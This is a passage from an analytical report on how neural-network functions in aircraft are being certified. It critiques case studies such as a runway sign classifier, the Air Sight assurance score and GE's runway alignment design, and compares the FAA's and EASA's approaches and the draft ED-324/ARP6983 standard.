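| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculation is | Engineers have tested enough flights to be 95% confident in the error figure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | One knot more wind does not move the suggestion by 4,000 feet |
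| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | The data include every permitted range of weight and temperature |

These requirements apply to the finished model, so an assessor can check them without knowing what any individual weight does. They are also much easier to write for cruise altitude than for images.

Although the network was only one component of a larger software system, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements. At Level D, however, Collins did not have to solve the problems of low-level requirements and structural coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that novel learned algorithms can be certified under existing processes, given robust data and analysis. The agreement supports that conclusion for a simple advisory function. The published accounts come largely from Collins, where Ford and one of the paper's three authors work.

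### Reading runway signs at Level C

*Runway Sign Classifier* goes one level higher, though without a regulator. It describes three planned versions of a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. The first shows the signs to the pilots, who still look out of the window, and needs Level D. The second can warn the crew, or brake automatically, if the aircraft is about to pass a holding position sign without the controller's approval. It needs Level C. The third helps an aircraft taxi by itself and needs Level B or A, depending on the aircraft type.

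These stages are cleaner than GE's because the task stays the same while its consequences grow. The developers built the first version in earlier work and the second for the Level C study, and they plan to work on the third.

For Level C, they kept the original network and added a second one. They made the two as different as they could, hoping the networks would not make the same mistakes.

| | First network | Second network |
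|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in a single step | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in its main part | 19 | 50 |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people also developed the two networks. A separate monitor compares the results and marks the output as invalid if the networks identify different signs or if their estimates of the sign's position differ too much. The developers argue that this arrangement lets the system reach Level C while each network needs only Level D.

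To compare positions, the monitor uses the rectangle that each network draws around the sign. It divides the area where the rectangles overlap by the total area they cover together:

agreement = area of overlap ÷ area of union.

Identical rectangles score 1, and rectangles that do not overlap score 0. The average on the test images was 0.66, and the developers set the minimum at 0.32. This minimum is lenient, since two rectangles of the same size pass with 0.33 when one is shifted sideways by half its width (the overlap is half a rectangle and the union is one and a half). The developers chose the minimum to keep the system's output available more than 95% of the time, and did not derive it from the number of dangerous errors that the monitor has to catch.

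### How the sign classifier met the objectives

The developers treated their datasets as the high-level requirements that DO-178C expects, and the trained networks as the low-level requirements and software design. They then checked that the low-level requirements complied with the high-level ones by testing the networks on the data. Their approach is closer to the FAA's view of what replaces low-level requirements than to GE's.

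If data are requirements, they need to be checked too. The developers wrote rules for the images, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways position. They tagged every image with the rules it satisfied and built a tool called DataTrace that links the tags to the written requirements. A reviewer can use it to find, for example, all the images taken in snow, of which there are only 48.

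This is better than giving a reviewer unlabelled images, and it shows how thin the data are. The rules allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations of conditions, but the developers' published table covers only 552 images, so more than half the combinations must be missing. The rules require each condition to be covered only separately, so a dataset could satisfy them without any images of snow at dusk. The weather counts also add up to only 480, which suggests that 72 images have no weather tag.

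The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images, but those images came from a simulator, so the result does not measure how well the network reads a dirty sign through a wet lens. The developers did not run the networks on aircraft hardware. They also left the camera and its image processing out of the study, reasoning that conventional methods can handle them.

The evidence for the 14 objectives that they count as directly met varies in strength. Peer review of the written requirements is ordinary good practice, but peer review of a trained network against design standards is harder to accept, because a reviewer can check the layout of the layers but learns almost nothing from the weights.

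The developers relied on the two-network design for four objectives that are familiar problems for neural networks: traceability from the network to its requirements, identification of derived low-level requirements, and two kinds of test coverage. The second network gives a reason to tolerate these problems but does not solve them. The developers include a fifth objective in this group, which concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control. They concluded in their analysis that conventional methods could meet it, but they did not do that work.

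Durand and colleagues also arrived at Level C for a perception function, a network that finds the runway during approach. They set the permitted probability of failure at 10⁻⁴ per approach. To address incomplete data, they trained the network on every runway where it would be used, which they call healthy overfitting. The network then never has to recognise an unfamiliar runway, although it still has to handle new weather and lighting.

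### Air Sight and its assurance score

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, tried to automate part of the assessment. Their example, Air Sight, is a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles in images from a surveillance aircraft. They classify a system on three scales and use the result to decide how much checking it needs:

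- **Criticality:** the usual assurance levels, from A to E. Air Sight is at D.
- **Autonomy:** EASA's levels, from 1A to 3B. Air Sight is at 2A.
- **Model type:** 1 for simple models such as linear regression, 2 for intermediate ones such as decision trees, and 3 for complex ones such as neural networks. Air Sight is at 3.

The third scale is useful because neither severity nor autonomy shows how hard a model is to understand. But it is too coarse to separate neural networks from one another. Collins's small altitude network would score 3, the same as Air Sight's much larger image network.

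The other two ratings are also open to question. Air Sight gives information to its operators, which would normally put it at 1A under EASA's 2024 definitions. Level D is based on severity classes meant to measure a failure's effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, not the results of tactical decisions. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that Air Sight's output may influence such decisions, so mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one could have grave consequences on the ground.

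Automated tests check the network's accuracy, its response to problems such as blur and partly hidden objects, and the quality of the dataset. Other checks, such as whether the system handles ambiguous images properly and whether operators can use it, combine software with human judgement. People also review documents and carry out audits. Each activity gets a score out of 100, and weighted averages combine these into four process scores and then a total.

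| Process | Examples of what it covers | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Dataset quality, documentation | 78.2 | 0.30 |
| Verification and validation | Accuracy, robustness, human factors | 90.0 | 0.35 |
| Quality assurance | Monitoring in service, usability, audits | 52.5 | 0.20 |
| Configuration management | Version control, handling of changes | 61.5 | 0.15 |

The total is

0.30 × 78.2 + 0.35 × 90.0 + 0.20 × 52.5 + 0.15 × 61.5 = 74.7,

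which Sridhar and colleagues call "Moderate Assurance". They conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for Level D.

An average does not support that conclusion. Under DO-178C, a developer has to meet every objective that applies, and good test results cannot make up for missing audits. On the study's scale, a score below 60 means "Insufficient Assurance", and quality assurance scored 52.5. If it had scored zero, the total would still have been 64.2, or "Limited Assurance". Usability scored 52 because operators had trouble interpreting the network's decisions in fast-changing scenes, yet it accounts for only 7% of the total. For a function that relies on human oversight, that difficulty should be a reason to stop.

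Sridhar and colleagues also added random noise to the images to imitate a poor sensor. With the noise, precision was 79% and recall 75%, so about one in five detections was wrong and the network missed one in four objects. They describe the loss of performance as minimal but do not give the figures for clean images. They considered the change in the network's predictions acceptable because it stayed below 30%, but they give no safety argument for that limit.

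The most useful part of the study is its plan for after approval. A network with fixed weights can become less accurate when its environment changes, for instance when a new type of vehicle appears. Sridhar and colleagues propose recertification if accuracy falls below a threshold, the data or the model changes by more than 30%, the system gets a new mission, or its developers change how it handles uncertain cases. They also propose periodic checks for gradual change between these events. The thresholds need a better basis, but a manufacturer would need some plan of this kind even for a Level D function.

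### Looking for reasons to doubt

A written argument gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, whereas a single score can hide a serious weakness. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* used the Overarching Properties to build such arguments for three publicly documented systems. Daw and Holloway, who co-wrote it, summarise what each argument relied on.

The assurance argument for the runway landing guide relied on the quality of the training data, measured performance, and a way to detect images unlike those in training. The collision avoidance network imitates a table of manoeuvres that experts have already validated, so its argument could combine mathematical proofs with protection during operation. The engine monitor combines a learned model with the known physics of the engine. Its argument drew on the model's behaviour and evidence from transfer learning (adapting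 a model trained on one set of data for use on another).

In assurance, a "defeater" is a gap or counterargument that would undermine a claim. Suppose a developer argues that a landing guide is safe because it found the runway in 99.9% of test images, and a reviewer objects that every image showed a dry runway. The developer then has to test wet runways, forbid landings on them, or give up the claim. Daw and Holloway report a similar benefit from applying the properties to ADIMA, an experimental detection network. Doing so revealed difficulties in specifying its operating conditions and verifying it thoroughly, which other approaches had left implicit.

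The method depends on someone thinking of the right objection, so an argument may still have a flaw even after every objection so far has been answered. A regulator also has no obvious point at which to stop looking. Even so, the method is more likely than Air Sight's average to reveal a problem that should block approval.

### Certification projects and research exercises

The table compares the functions. Asterisks mark EASA levels inferred from the 2024 definitions, and the collision avoidance ratings come from GE's comparison of candidate functions.

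| Function | Severity and assurance level | EASA level | Model | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Cruise Level | Minor, D | 1B* | Small neural network | Design, operating conditions, training data, test results | Certification project; FAA agreed the means of compliance |
| Runway sign classifier | Major, C | 1A* for warnings, 2A* for braking | Two image networks | Tagged data, tests, reviews, comparison of the networks | Research |
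| Air Sight | Minor, D | 2A | One image network | Automated checks and manual reviews, combined in a score | Research |
| Runway landing guide | Depends on use | Depends on use | Image network | Data quality, performance, detection of unfamiliar images | Research |
| Collision avoidance | Major to catastrophic | 2 or 3 | Network that imitates a table | Mathematical proofs, protection during operation | Research |
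| Engine monitor | Depends on use | Depends on use | Learned model combined with physics | Model behaviour, transfer learning | Research |

Only Recommended Cruise Level has evidence requirements that a regulator is known to have accepted. For the others, the researchers chose the evidence and judged whether it was enough. Their work can show that a method is feasible, but a regulator might have rejected the peer review of a neural network or asked for photographs of real signs.

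Even the Collins agreement does not approve a product. An issue paper settles how the applicant will show compliance. The applicant still has to produce the evidence, and the FAA has to accept it. Approval under a technical standard order does not by itself allow equipment to be installed in an aircraft. Ford told the panel that Collins had "proved it could be done", but neither Evans nor Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has approved equipment containing the network or that anyone has flown it in service.

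In Europe, several aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers have applied to EASA for approval of AI systems. EASA handles these early applications through special conditions and other project documents based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025, but did not name the applicants or functions. It is unclear whether EASA granted any by then. In 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still used the runway sign classifier as its Level C example, although an approved product would have been more obvious.

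Some learned functions already run on test aircraft. Jean-Guillaume Durand of air taxi developer Joby Aviation told the same panel as Ford that Joby uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. In one demonstration, an aircraft taxiing by itself stopped for an unexpected object without pilot action. Experimental aircraft can carry equipment that no regulator has certified, so a function may have flown many times and still be years from approval.

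## What regulators and standards admit at each stage

The FAA encourages companies to gain experience with learned functions on experimental aircraft and small drones before proposing them for airliners. Its 2024 roadmap gives an order for introducing such functions but few firm dates. EASA has ruled out the two highest assurance levels for now, and the first issue of the industry standard meant to serve both regulators will also exclude them.

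### The FAA's two ladders

Under the FAA's "incremental approach", companies bring real projects to the agency and agree on criteria for each one in an issue paper, as Collins did for its cruise-altitude network. If a project ends in special conditions, these record the final criteria, which later applicants can learn from. The FAA chose not to begin with a single guideline for all AI because nobody yet knows what evidence every kind of system will need, and it thought the techniques and their uses might vary too much for one guideline to fit.

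Companies are supposed to start with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. The FAA would then allow more critical functions as experience accumulates, so the design assurance levels would rise from D towards A.

The FAA also has a second scale, based on the type of aircraft, which it calls the safety continuum. This is the range of risk that society accepts in different kinds of flying. People expect the highest level of safety from scheduled passenger flights and accept less from experimental research flights and drones. A company can therefore fly a network on an experimental aircraft without the assurance that an airline would need for the same network.

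An aircraft's position on this second ladder can greatly change the required level. On an airliner, a system that could cause loss of control would normally need Level A. For a small drone, the FAA suggests that Level D may be appropriate. The roadmap does not explain why, but the obvious reason is that nobody is aboard, so the danger is to people on the ground, and a light drone over an empty field threatens very few of them. A drone's flight control, which can crash the aircraft, could therefore have the same assurance level as the battery monitor in an airliner's flight recorder, which cannot affect the flight.

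Developers can use the aircraft ladder to work on hard technical problems early. GE left image processing until last, but a drone company could start with camera-based landing at Level D, record thousands of landings, and learn which lighting conditions cause the network to lose track of the landing pad.

The company would learn a lot about the network from that, but much less about assurance. Level D does not call for low-level requirements or code coverage measurements, and experimental flights require even less. A company could therefore fly successfully for years and still not know how to meet the requirements of Level C.

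### What the FAA planned to publish

The FAA intends to build its guidance in the same order, beginning with neural networks of low criticality and finishing with the most critical aircraft systems. The roadmap has this schedule for its policy documents:

| Document | Purpose | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Tells applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification with the FAA early | Draft in late 2024 |
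| Policy memo | Lists points for the FAA and an applicant to consider when they write an issue paper | Draft in late 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Record settled policy for particular uses, drawn from several issue papers | Early 2026 |
| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance, harmonised with other regulators | None |

The FAA planned to update the roadmap periodically, but no second version seems to have appeared. It is unclear how many of the policy documents came out on time. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, though that does not rule out earlier drafts or finished documents.

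The Air Current reported that the FAA had postponed its safety continuum for powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. This policy will specify target levels of safety for electric air taxis, whose makers are among those that most want learned functions. In July 2025 the FAA expected to release it by the end of that year, but it later moved the date to mid-2026. Until a manufacturer knows the target level of safety, it cannot be sure what assurance level a learned function will need.

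The FAA wrote in 2024 that, with focused research, harmonised assurance methods for high-criticality systems "might be possible in three to five years", which would mean between 2027 and 2029. The estimate covers only learned AI, which does not keep learning in service. The FAA expected AI that does to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

To inform its policy, the FAA wants to study three kinds of neural network: one that replaces a slow calculation, as in Collins's project; one that recognises features in an image as a monitoring tool; and a perception network that interprets the space around the aircraft. This is sensible, because a policy based only on the first kind would assume that engineers can calculate the right answer for every test. The FAA is also funding research on critical systems before it has approved anything comparable, which allowed GE to work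 on a Level A function.

### EASA's limit at Level C

EASA's initial position is stricter. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will accept only learned components that contain no items at assurance levels A or B. The components must also use offline supervised learning, which means developers train the model on examples with known answers before it enters service. An applicant cannot avoid the limit by claiming a lower level simply because the network is a small part of a larger system.

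EASA set these limits because operating experience is scarce and accepted assurance techniques for learned functions are lacking. It intends to revisit the limits as the techniques improve.

The strongest objection to such a limit is that it may keep useful technology out of aircraft. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications can improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. A network that finds the runway in fog might prevent accidents even if it occasionally made mistakes. But the limit applies to the assurance level of the item, so a designer may be able to keep much of the benefit by giving the network a less critical job. For example, the same network could point out the runway to pilots who can check it against other instruments, and this use might need only Level C.

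Under US guidance for small aeroplanes, Level C can be enough for the main attitude display of a light single-engine aeroplane. A limit at Level C, which excludes Levels A and B, would therefore still allow some systems that could cause a fatal crash.

### The European rules in progress

EASA is turning its guidance into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA wants the specifications to cover the areas of aviation named in the Act first, in a form that could be extended to other areas later.

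The specifications cover AI Levels 1 and 2, where the system assists a person or acts under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace reports that they include both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without being given the right answers. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it has deliberately limited the criticality of the systems at first and does not allow safety-related systems to learn during operation.

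The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a tighter limit on AI's authority. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This position would exclude most of the Level 2 functions that matter for safety, including some that a pilot could override. The association has good reason to worry about systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. But conventional autopilots already act without the pilot approving each movement, so an objection to any automated authority would apply to them too.

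According to AVweb, comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal, once planned for 2026, so manufacturers had no finished rules to comply with.

An amendment to the AI Act has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission's proposal for the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), also covered the EU's basic aviation regulation. The delay may give EASA useful extra time, because the technical standard it hoped to rely on is late.

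### What the draft standard covers

That standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, has worked on learned systems since 2019. It includes manufacturers, regulators and universities. The committee's presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft.

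The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is a bounded set of one or more learned models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat this set as a single entity for assurance. For example, a runway detector might shrink each camera image, pass it through a network, and convert the network's output into a position. If the shrinking step blurs the runway edge, the detector can fail even though the network works as trained. An assessor therefore needs to consider all three steps together. In 2023, GE had similarly grouped each battery network with the input conditioner that protects it.

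A constituent can contain several items of hardware and software, or it can be one part of a single item. Conventional system standards apply at the levels above it, and DO-178C and its hardware counterpart apply to the code and electronics that implement it. The new standard covers the level between them.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, working down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The draft adds another V for learning, which makes a W. Developers first write requirements for the constituent. They collect data and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing, then train the model and check it against the requirements. They implement the model in the aircraft's software and hardware and begin the second V only after this check.

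Going from one V to the other can introduce errors. Suppose a trained network stores a weight as 0.3712, but the aircraft's computer rounds it to 0.37 to save memory. Thousands of such changes could shift the output, even though a single one may have no effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that testing individual items cannot establish whether the installed model still matches the trained one. Engineers have to check this after integrating the model into the wider software or system.

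### How the objectives scale, and why they stop at C

Developers still carry out the usual functional hazard assessment. Its result determines which objectives they must meet and what records they must produce, so a Level C constituent has more requirements than a Level D one. In August 2025, the committee still considered the number of objectives provisional.

If the assessment gives a level above C, developers cannot use the standard. The SAE International and EUROCAE presentation justifies this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute it to the committee's lack of agreement on guidance for Levels A and B. The standard depends on consensus among companies and regulators.

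The committee's idea of safety also fits the lower levels better. It treats a deployed model as ordinary software, either correct or incorrect, but counts it as correct if its performance reaches a threshold with an acceptable amount of error. A network that misreads one sign in a thousand could therefore count as correct if its requirements allow that error rate. This works when a mistake causes a nuisance or some extra work for the crew, but it helps little with a catastrophic failure condition, for which the target is one failure in a billion flight hours.

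Issue 1 is also limited to supervised models that do not change in service, and it leaves out information security and human factors. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic management. EASA's proposed specifications also include unsupervised learning. If EASA adopts them in that form, manufacturers using that technique will have rules to meet but no matching guidance in Issue 1.

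### A missed publication date

SAE's first ballot on the draft of issue 1 ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened a public consultation that August. A second SAE ballot was due in March 2026, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026.

The committee missed the June target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which cites the draft, recorded the same status on 2 October. Because the text is not final, the limits described here could still change. EUROCAE also expects reports on human factors and information security by the end of the year, and worked examples and supporting information for the standard in June 2027.

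Issue 2 is meant to add more learning techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. EUROCAE plans a separate study of what that would require, also for June 2027. The committee has not committed in its published plans to covering Level A or B in issue 2. Adding techniques would widen the choice of methods for a given function but would not raise the permitted assurance level.

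### Guidance first or applications first

EASA wants usable guidance in place before it approves the first learned systems, whereas the FAA wants to derive its guidance from approved projects. EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020 and its first technical guidance in December 2021. The FAA did not release a roadmap until 2024.

Because EASA publishes its objectives first, a manufacturer can see what evidence to collect before it spends money on data and training. Every applicant starts from the same objectives, and outsiders can criticise them. The risk is that EASA writes objectives for systems that nobody has taken through certification, and some of these objectives are hard research problems. One requires numerical bounds on generalisation, meaning how much worse a model might perform on new inputs than on its training data. EASA has had to support a research project, MLEAP,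 to look for practical ways to meet that objective.

The FAA's order lets engineers and officials test an evidence requirement on an actual product before applying it generally. Evans quotes a panellist who described this as "building from concrete examples". But if the details stay in an issue paper written for the first applicant, the second gets less help. The FAA concedes in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. The FAA's examples may also be unrepresentative, because companies tend to begin with functions that are easy to assess.

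In practice the two regulators' approaches are closer than these descriptions suggest. EASA already handles early applications through project-specific conditions, and the FAA helps develop the joint standard. In *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024) credited EASA's early work and the industry experience it led to with helping to shape the American roadmap.

They disagree more about what the evidence should describe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process and wants applicants to measure the finished model, using the six characteristics it has described to industry. For conventional software, by contrast, the FAA relies on a disciplined process.

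Assessors need evidence from both the development process and tests of the network. A developer might keep perfect records and still produce a network that fails in snow, which only testing would reveal. Test results might be excellent because some test images were also in the training set, which an assessor would discover only by examining the process.

EASA's conditions for recognising the standard are that it remains usable for both aircraft and air traffic management, covers the whole life of a learned constituent, and reflects experience from a wide range of projects.

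If the regulators' requirements do not converge, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, argue that the cost could make learned systems uneconomic. They have a commercial interest in a single approval, but the concern is reasonable for a small function that saves only a little fuel. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the US–EU agreement on accepting each other's certification findings.

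The American order works better at the lowest stages, where a poor choice of evidence does little harm and a real project quickly exposes it. It is harder to defend for Levels A and B, where a first project would put lives at risk, so regulators need to agree on the evidence before anyone relies on the system.

### Which parts of the grid are open

The grid below applies these positions to supervised models that stay fixed in service on a large aeroplane. It assumes the learned item has the same assurance level as its function. "Open" means a regulator will consider an application, not that approval is likely. The FAA entries are inferences from the agency's roadmap and existing rules, because the FAA does not use EASA's AI levels.

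| Severity and assurance level | AI Level 1: informs or advises | AI Level 2: acts, and a human can intervene | AI Level 3: acts with little or no human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (A) or hazardous (B) | EASA: closed. FAA: not excluded, but no accepted method | EASA: closed. FAA: no accepted method, and existing rules assume a crew |
| Major (C) | EASA: open, project by project. FAA: open in principle, preferably after experience at Level D | EASA: open, project by project. FAA: open in principle, preferably after experience at Level D | EASA: draft guidance only. FAA: existing rules assume a crew |
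| Minor (D) | EASA: open, project by project. FAA: open, with a method agreed for Recommended Cruise Level | EASA: open, project by project. FAA: open, project by project | EASA: draft guidance only. FAA: existing rules assume a crew |

What can be assured also depends on the type of aircraft. For a small drone, the FAA's suggestion of Level D makes it feasible to assure some functions that could cause loss of control, even if no pilot supervises them closely. For a light aeroplane, the draft standard covers some catastrophic failure conditions.

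The uses in the closed cells need different developments before they can be admitted. For those in the right-hand column, EASA must first finish the guidance in Proposed Issue 3 of its Concept Paper, then write rules for Level 3, which its first proposal does not cover. EASA describes Issue 3 as the last Concept Paper planned under its current roadmap, so further progress will depend on rulemaking and projects.

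The top row depends on better assurance techniques and more experience, but neither regulator has defined how much would be enough. They could, for instance, require a certain number of approved Level C systems, several years of service without unexplained errors, or a successful trial of a method on a function whose correct answers are known. Without such a test, regulators could keep the limit after the methods are good enough, or lift it under commercial pressure before they are.

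GE's runway alignment system belongs in the top row, at AI Level 2 or 3 depending on the scenario. EASA would not currently accept it, and the draft standard would not apply to it. Even the Cessna in GE's training images would typically need Level B, which is above the limit.

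## The last stage: runway perception with catastrophic consequences

GE's runway alignment system takes over the steering at touchdown and has to keep the aircraft near the middle of the runway, pointing straight along it, until it stops. Paul and colleagues suggest the system could land an aircraft whose pilots have lost consciousness, as the crew of Helios Airways Flight 522 did in 2005, or assist pilots who are well. The system is a paper design built around a small neural network and a set of images published by other researchers. GE's engineers used it to find which parts of their battery-monitor arguments would no longer hold when a failure could kill people.

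### How the system steers

Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway. Each camera feeds its own runway perception subsystem, which has an input filter and a neural network. The camera unit first shrinks and adjusts the image. The filter then rejects any image too unlike the training data, and the network uses the rest to estimate the aircraft's crosstrack position, *d*, and heading angle, *θ*. The crosstrack position is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline. The heading angle is the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the centreline.

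The flight management system, a computer that normally handles the route, receives all three pairs of estimates. It combines them with other sensor data, calculates a correction and sends commands to the autopilot. Today's flight management systems don't handle automatic landing, so GE's engineers had to assume a future system that would.

The controller needs estimates of both position and heading to steer well. Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline, points 3° to the right and is rolling at 35 metres per second, a plausible speed for a light turboprop just after touchdown. It is moving sideways at 35 × sin 3° = 1.8 metres per second, so it will reach the centreline in about a second and must straighten up before then. With only the position estimate, the controller would steer further right and overshoot, while with only the heading estimate it would straighten the nose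 and leave the aircraft 2 metres to the left.

### Two scenarios and their EASA levels

In GE's first scenario, which its engineers put at EASA Level 2, a human supervises the landing and can override the autopilot. In the second, which they put at Level 3B, there is no human, and the flight management system and autopilot are certified for fully autonomous landing.

The second label is right, but the first depends on which edition of EASA's definitions is used. Paul and colleagues cite the 2023 roadmap, in which EASA defined Level 3A by decisions and actions "overridable by the human", so the first scenario belongs at 3A. Under EASA's 2024 definitions, it belongs at Level 2 as long as the pilot watches the whole landing roll and can disconnect the autopilot throughout. More specifically, it fits 2A, because the division of tasks doesn't change during the landing.

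EASA's announcement of the draft Level 3 guidance described operations in which the end user is remote or absent, so GE's label applies only with a capable pilot aboard. That excludes the emergency GE gave as a reason for building the system, in which the pilots are unconscious and cannot override it. Since a system permanently keeps its highest EASA level, a product sold for both normal flights and this emergency would be at 3B even with a healthy crew.

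GE's engineers treat a failure as catastrophic in both scenarios, so they give the supervising pilot no credit for rescuing the aircraft.

### The images and the network

The images come from the *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), which pairs each image with the aircraft's true position and heading. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, moving along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. A simulated camera on the right wing took one frame per second in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under an overcast sky. The network's developers trained it on 179,327 images and tested it on another 26,396. Both sets have about the same number of images from each of the four conditions.

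At one frame per second, the training set amounts to about 50 hours on the runway. It has many images but little variety, because they all show the same paint and surroundings from the same spot on the same aircraft. GE's design also has cameras on the nose and the left wing. When the aircraft is exactly on the centreline, the nose camera is directly above the line and the right-wing camera is several metres to the right. A network trained on images from one of these cameras would misjudge the aircraft's position if it were given images from the other. GE's engineers describe no images or networks for the nose and left-wing cameras, so they have a trained network for only one of their three subsystems.

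The images are also very small by the time they reach the network. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, devised the processing for an earlier network of the same kind:

1. Crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. Resize the image to 128 by 256 pixels and convert it to grey.
3. Divide it into 128 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and replace each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. This leaves an image of 8 by 16 pixels.
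4. Raise or lower all the pixels together until their average is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and the network receives 128. The third step keeps the painted lines visible. A white line that covers a sixteenth of a square turns the whole square white, whereas an ordinary average would make it only slightly lighter than its neighbours. But a reflective puddle or a lamp in the square can have the same effect. The fourth step cancels a uniform change in brightness, such as one caused by a passing cloud, but it cannot restore contrast that has disappeared in the dark.

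GE describes the network as four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons, followed by the two outputs. The first layer presumably just holds the 128 pixels, because the earlier network had the same 16, 8 and 8 neurons after its input. On that reading, the network has

128×16 + 16×8 + 8×8 + 8×2 = 2,256 weights,

which is tiny for an image network. Julian and colleagues wanted a small network partly so that Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, could analyse it quickly. Paul and colleagues report no such analysis, so they accepted the loss of detail without using the main benefit it was meant to bring.

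### What the loss figures mean

The developers trained one network for each of the four lighting conditions and a fifth on all the images together. GE chose the fifth. The table gives each network's loss, a measure of error, on test images from each condition.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
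| Overcast only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the combined network generalises across lighting conditions. It performs far better across all four than the specialised networks do, but its loss at night is still about five times its average daytime loss. Training on a larger share of night images might not help, since the network trained only on night images did worse at night than the combined one. Perhaps the shrunken night images no longer contain enough information. Repeating the training with larger images could test this.

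The figures are not distances. The loss is a mean squared error, which the developers calculated by squaring the errors in both outputs and averaging over the images:

loss = average of [(error in *d*)² + (error in *θ*)²].

GE does not make clear whether the developers added the two squares, as in the formula above, or averaged them, which would halve the result. Even if they added them, with *d* in metres and *θ* in degrees, a loss of 15.7 could result from many different errors. The network could be wrong in every image by 4 metres in position alone or by 4° in heading alone. It could also be perfect on nine images out of ten and wrong by 12.5 metres on the tenth. A flight management system might smooth out occasional large errors like that, but not a constant 4-metre bias, which would pull the aircraft steadily to one side.

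The loss also gives an error of one metre the same weight as an error of one degree. But Julian and colleagues set the rudder command to 0.015*d* + 0.008*θ*, so in their controller a one-metre error had almost twice the effect of a one-degree error. Two networks with the same loss could therefore steer quite differently.

A better test is to let the network steer and measure where the aircraft goes. Julian and colleagues did this with their own network in 400 simulated runs set between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 metres off the centreline and up to 20° off the runway heading. After 20 seconds it was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline, and never more than about a metre.

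They then searched for the smallest changes to the images that would push the aircraft more than 10 metres off centre. Changing each pixel by up to 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 26 steps was enough. The search also showed that the network was much easier to fool as the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. Random changes of up to 0.035 never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres, so a test with random noise would have missed the problem. GE's network uses the same image processing and may share this weakness, but its average loss cannot show whether it does, and Paul and colleagues report no runs in which the network steers an aircraft.

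### Whether taxiing images can stand for a landing

Judging by its name, the dataset is for taxiing. Julian and colleagues simulated the same aircraft on the same runway at 5 metres per second, about the speed of a bicycle, and so did *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). GE's system has to start operating at several times that speed.

There is a reasonable case for using the images anyway. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) treats following the centreline as the same objective during taxi, during take-off and after landing, and a sharp image shows where the aircraft is at any speed.

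Real images from a landing roll would not always be sharp or level, though. Just after touchdown the nose wheel may still be in the air, which tilts the cameras upwards. A crosswind can leave one wing low, and vibration and speed can blur the picture. GE's description of the data covers lighting but none of these effects.

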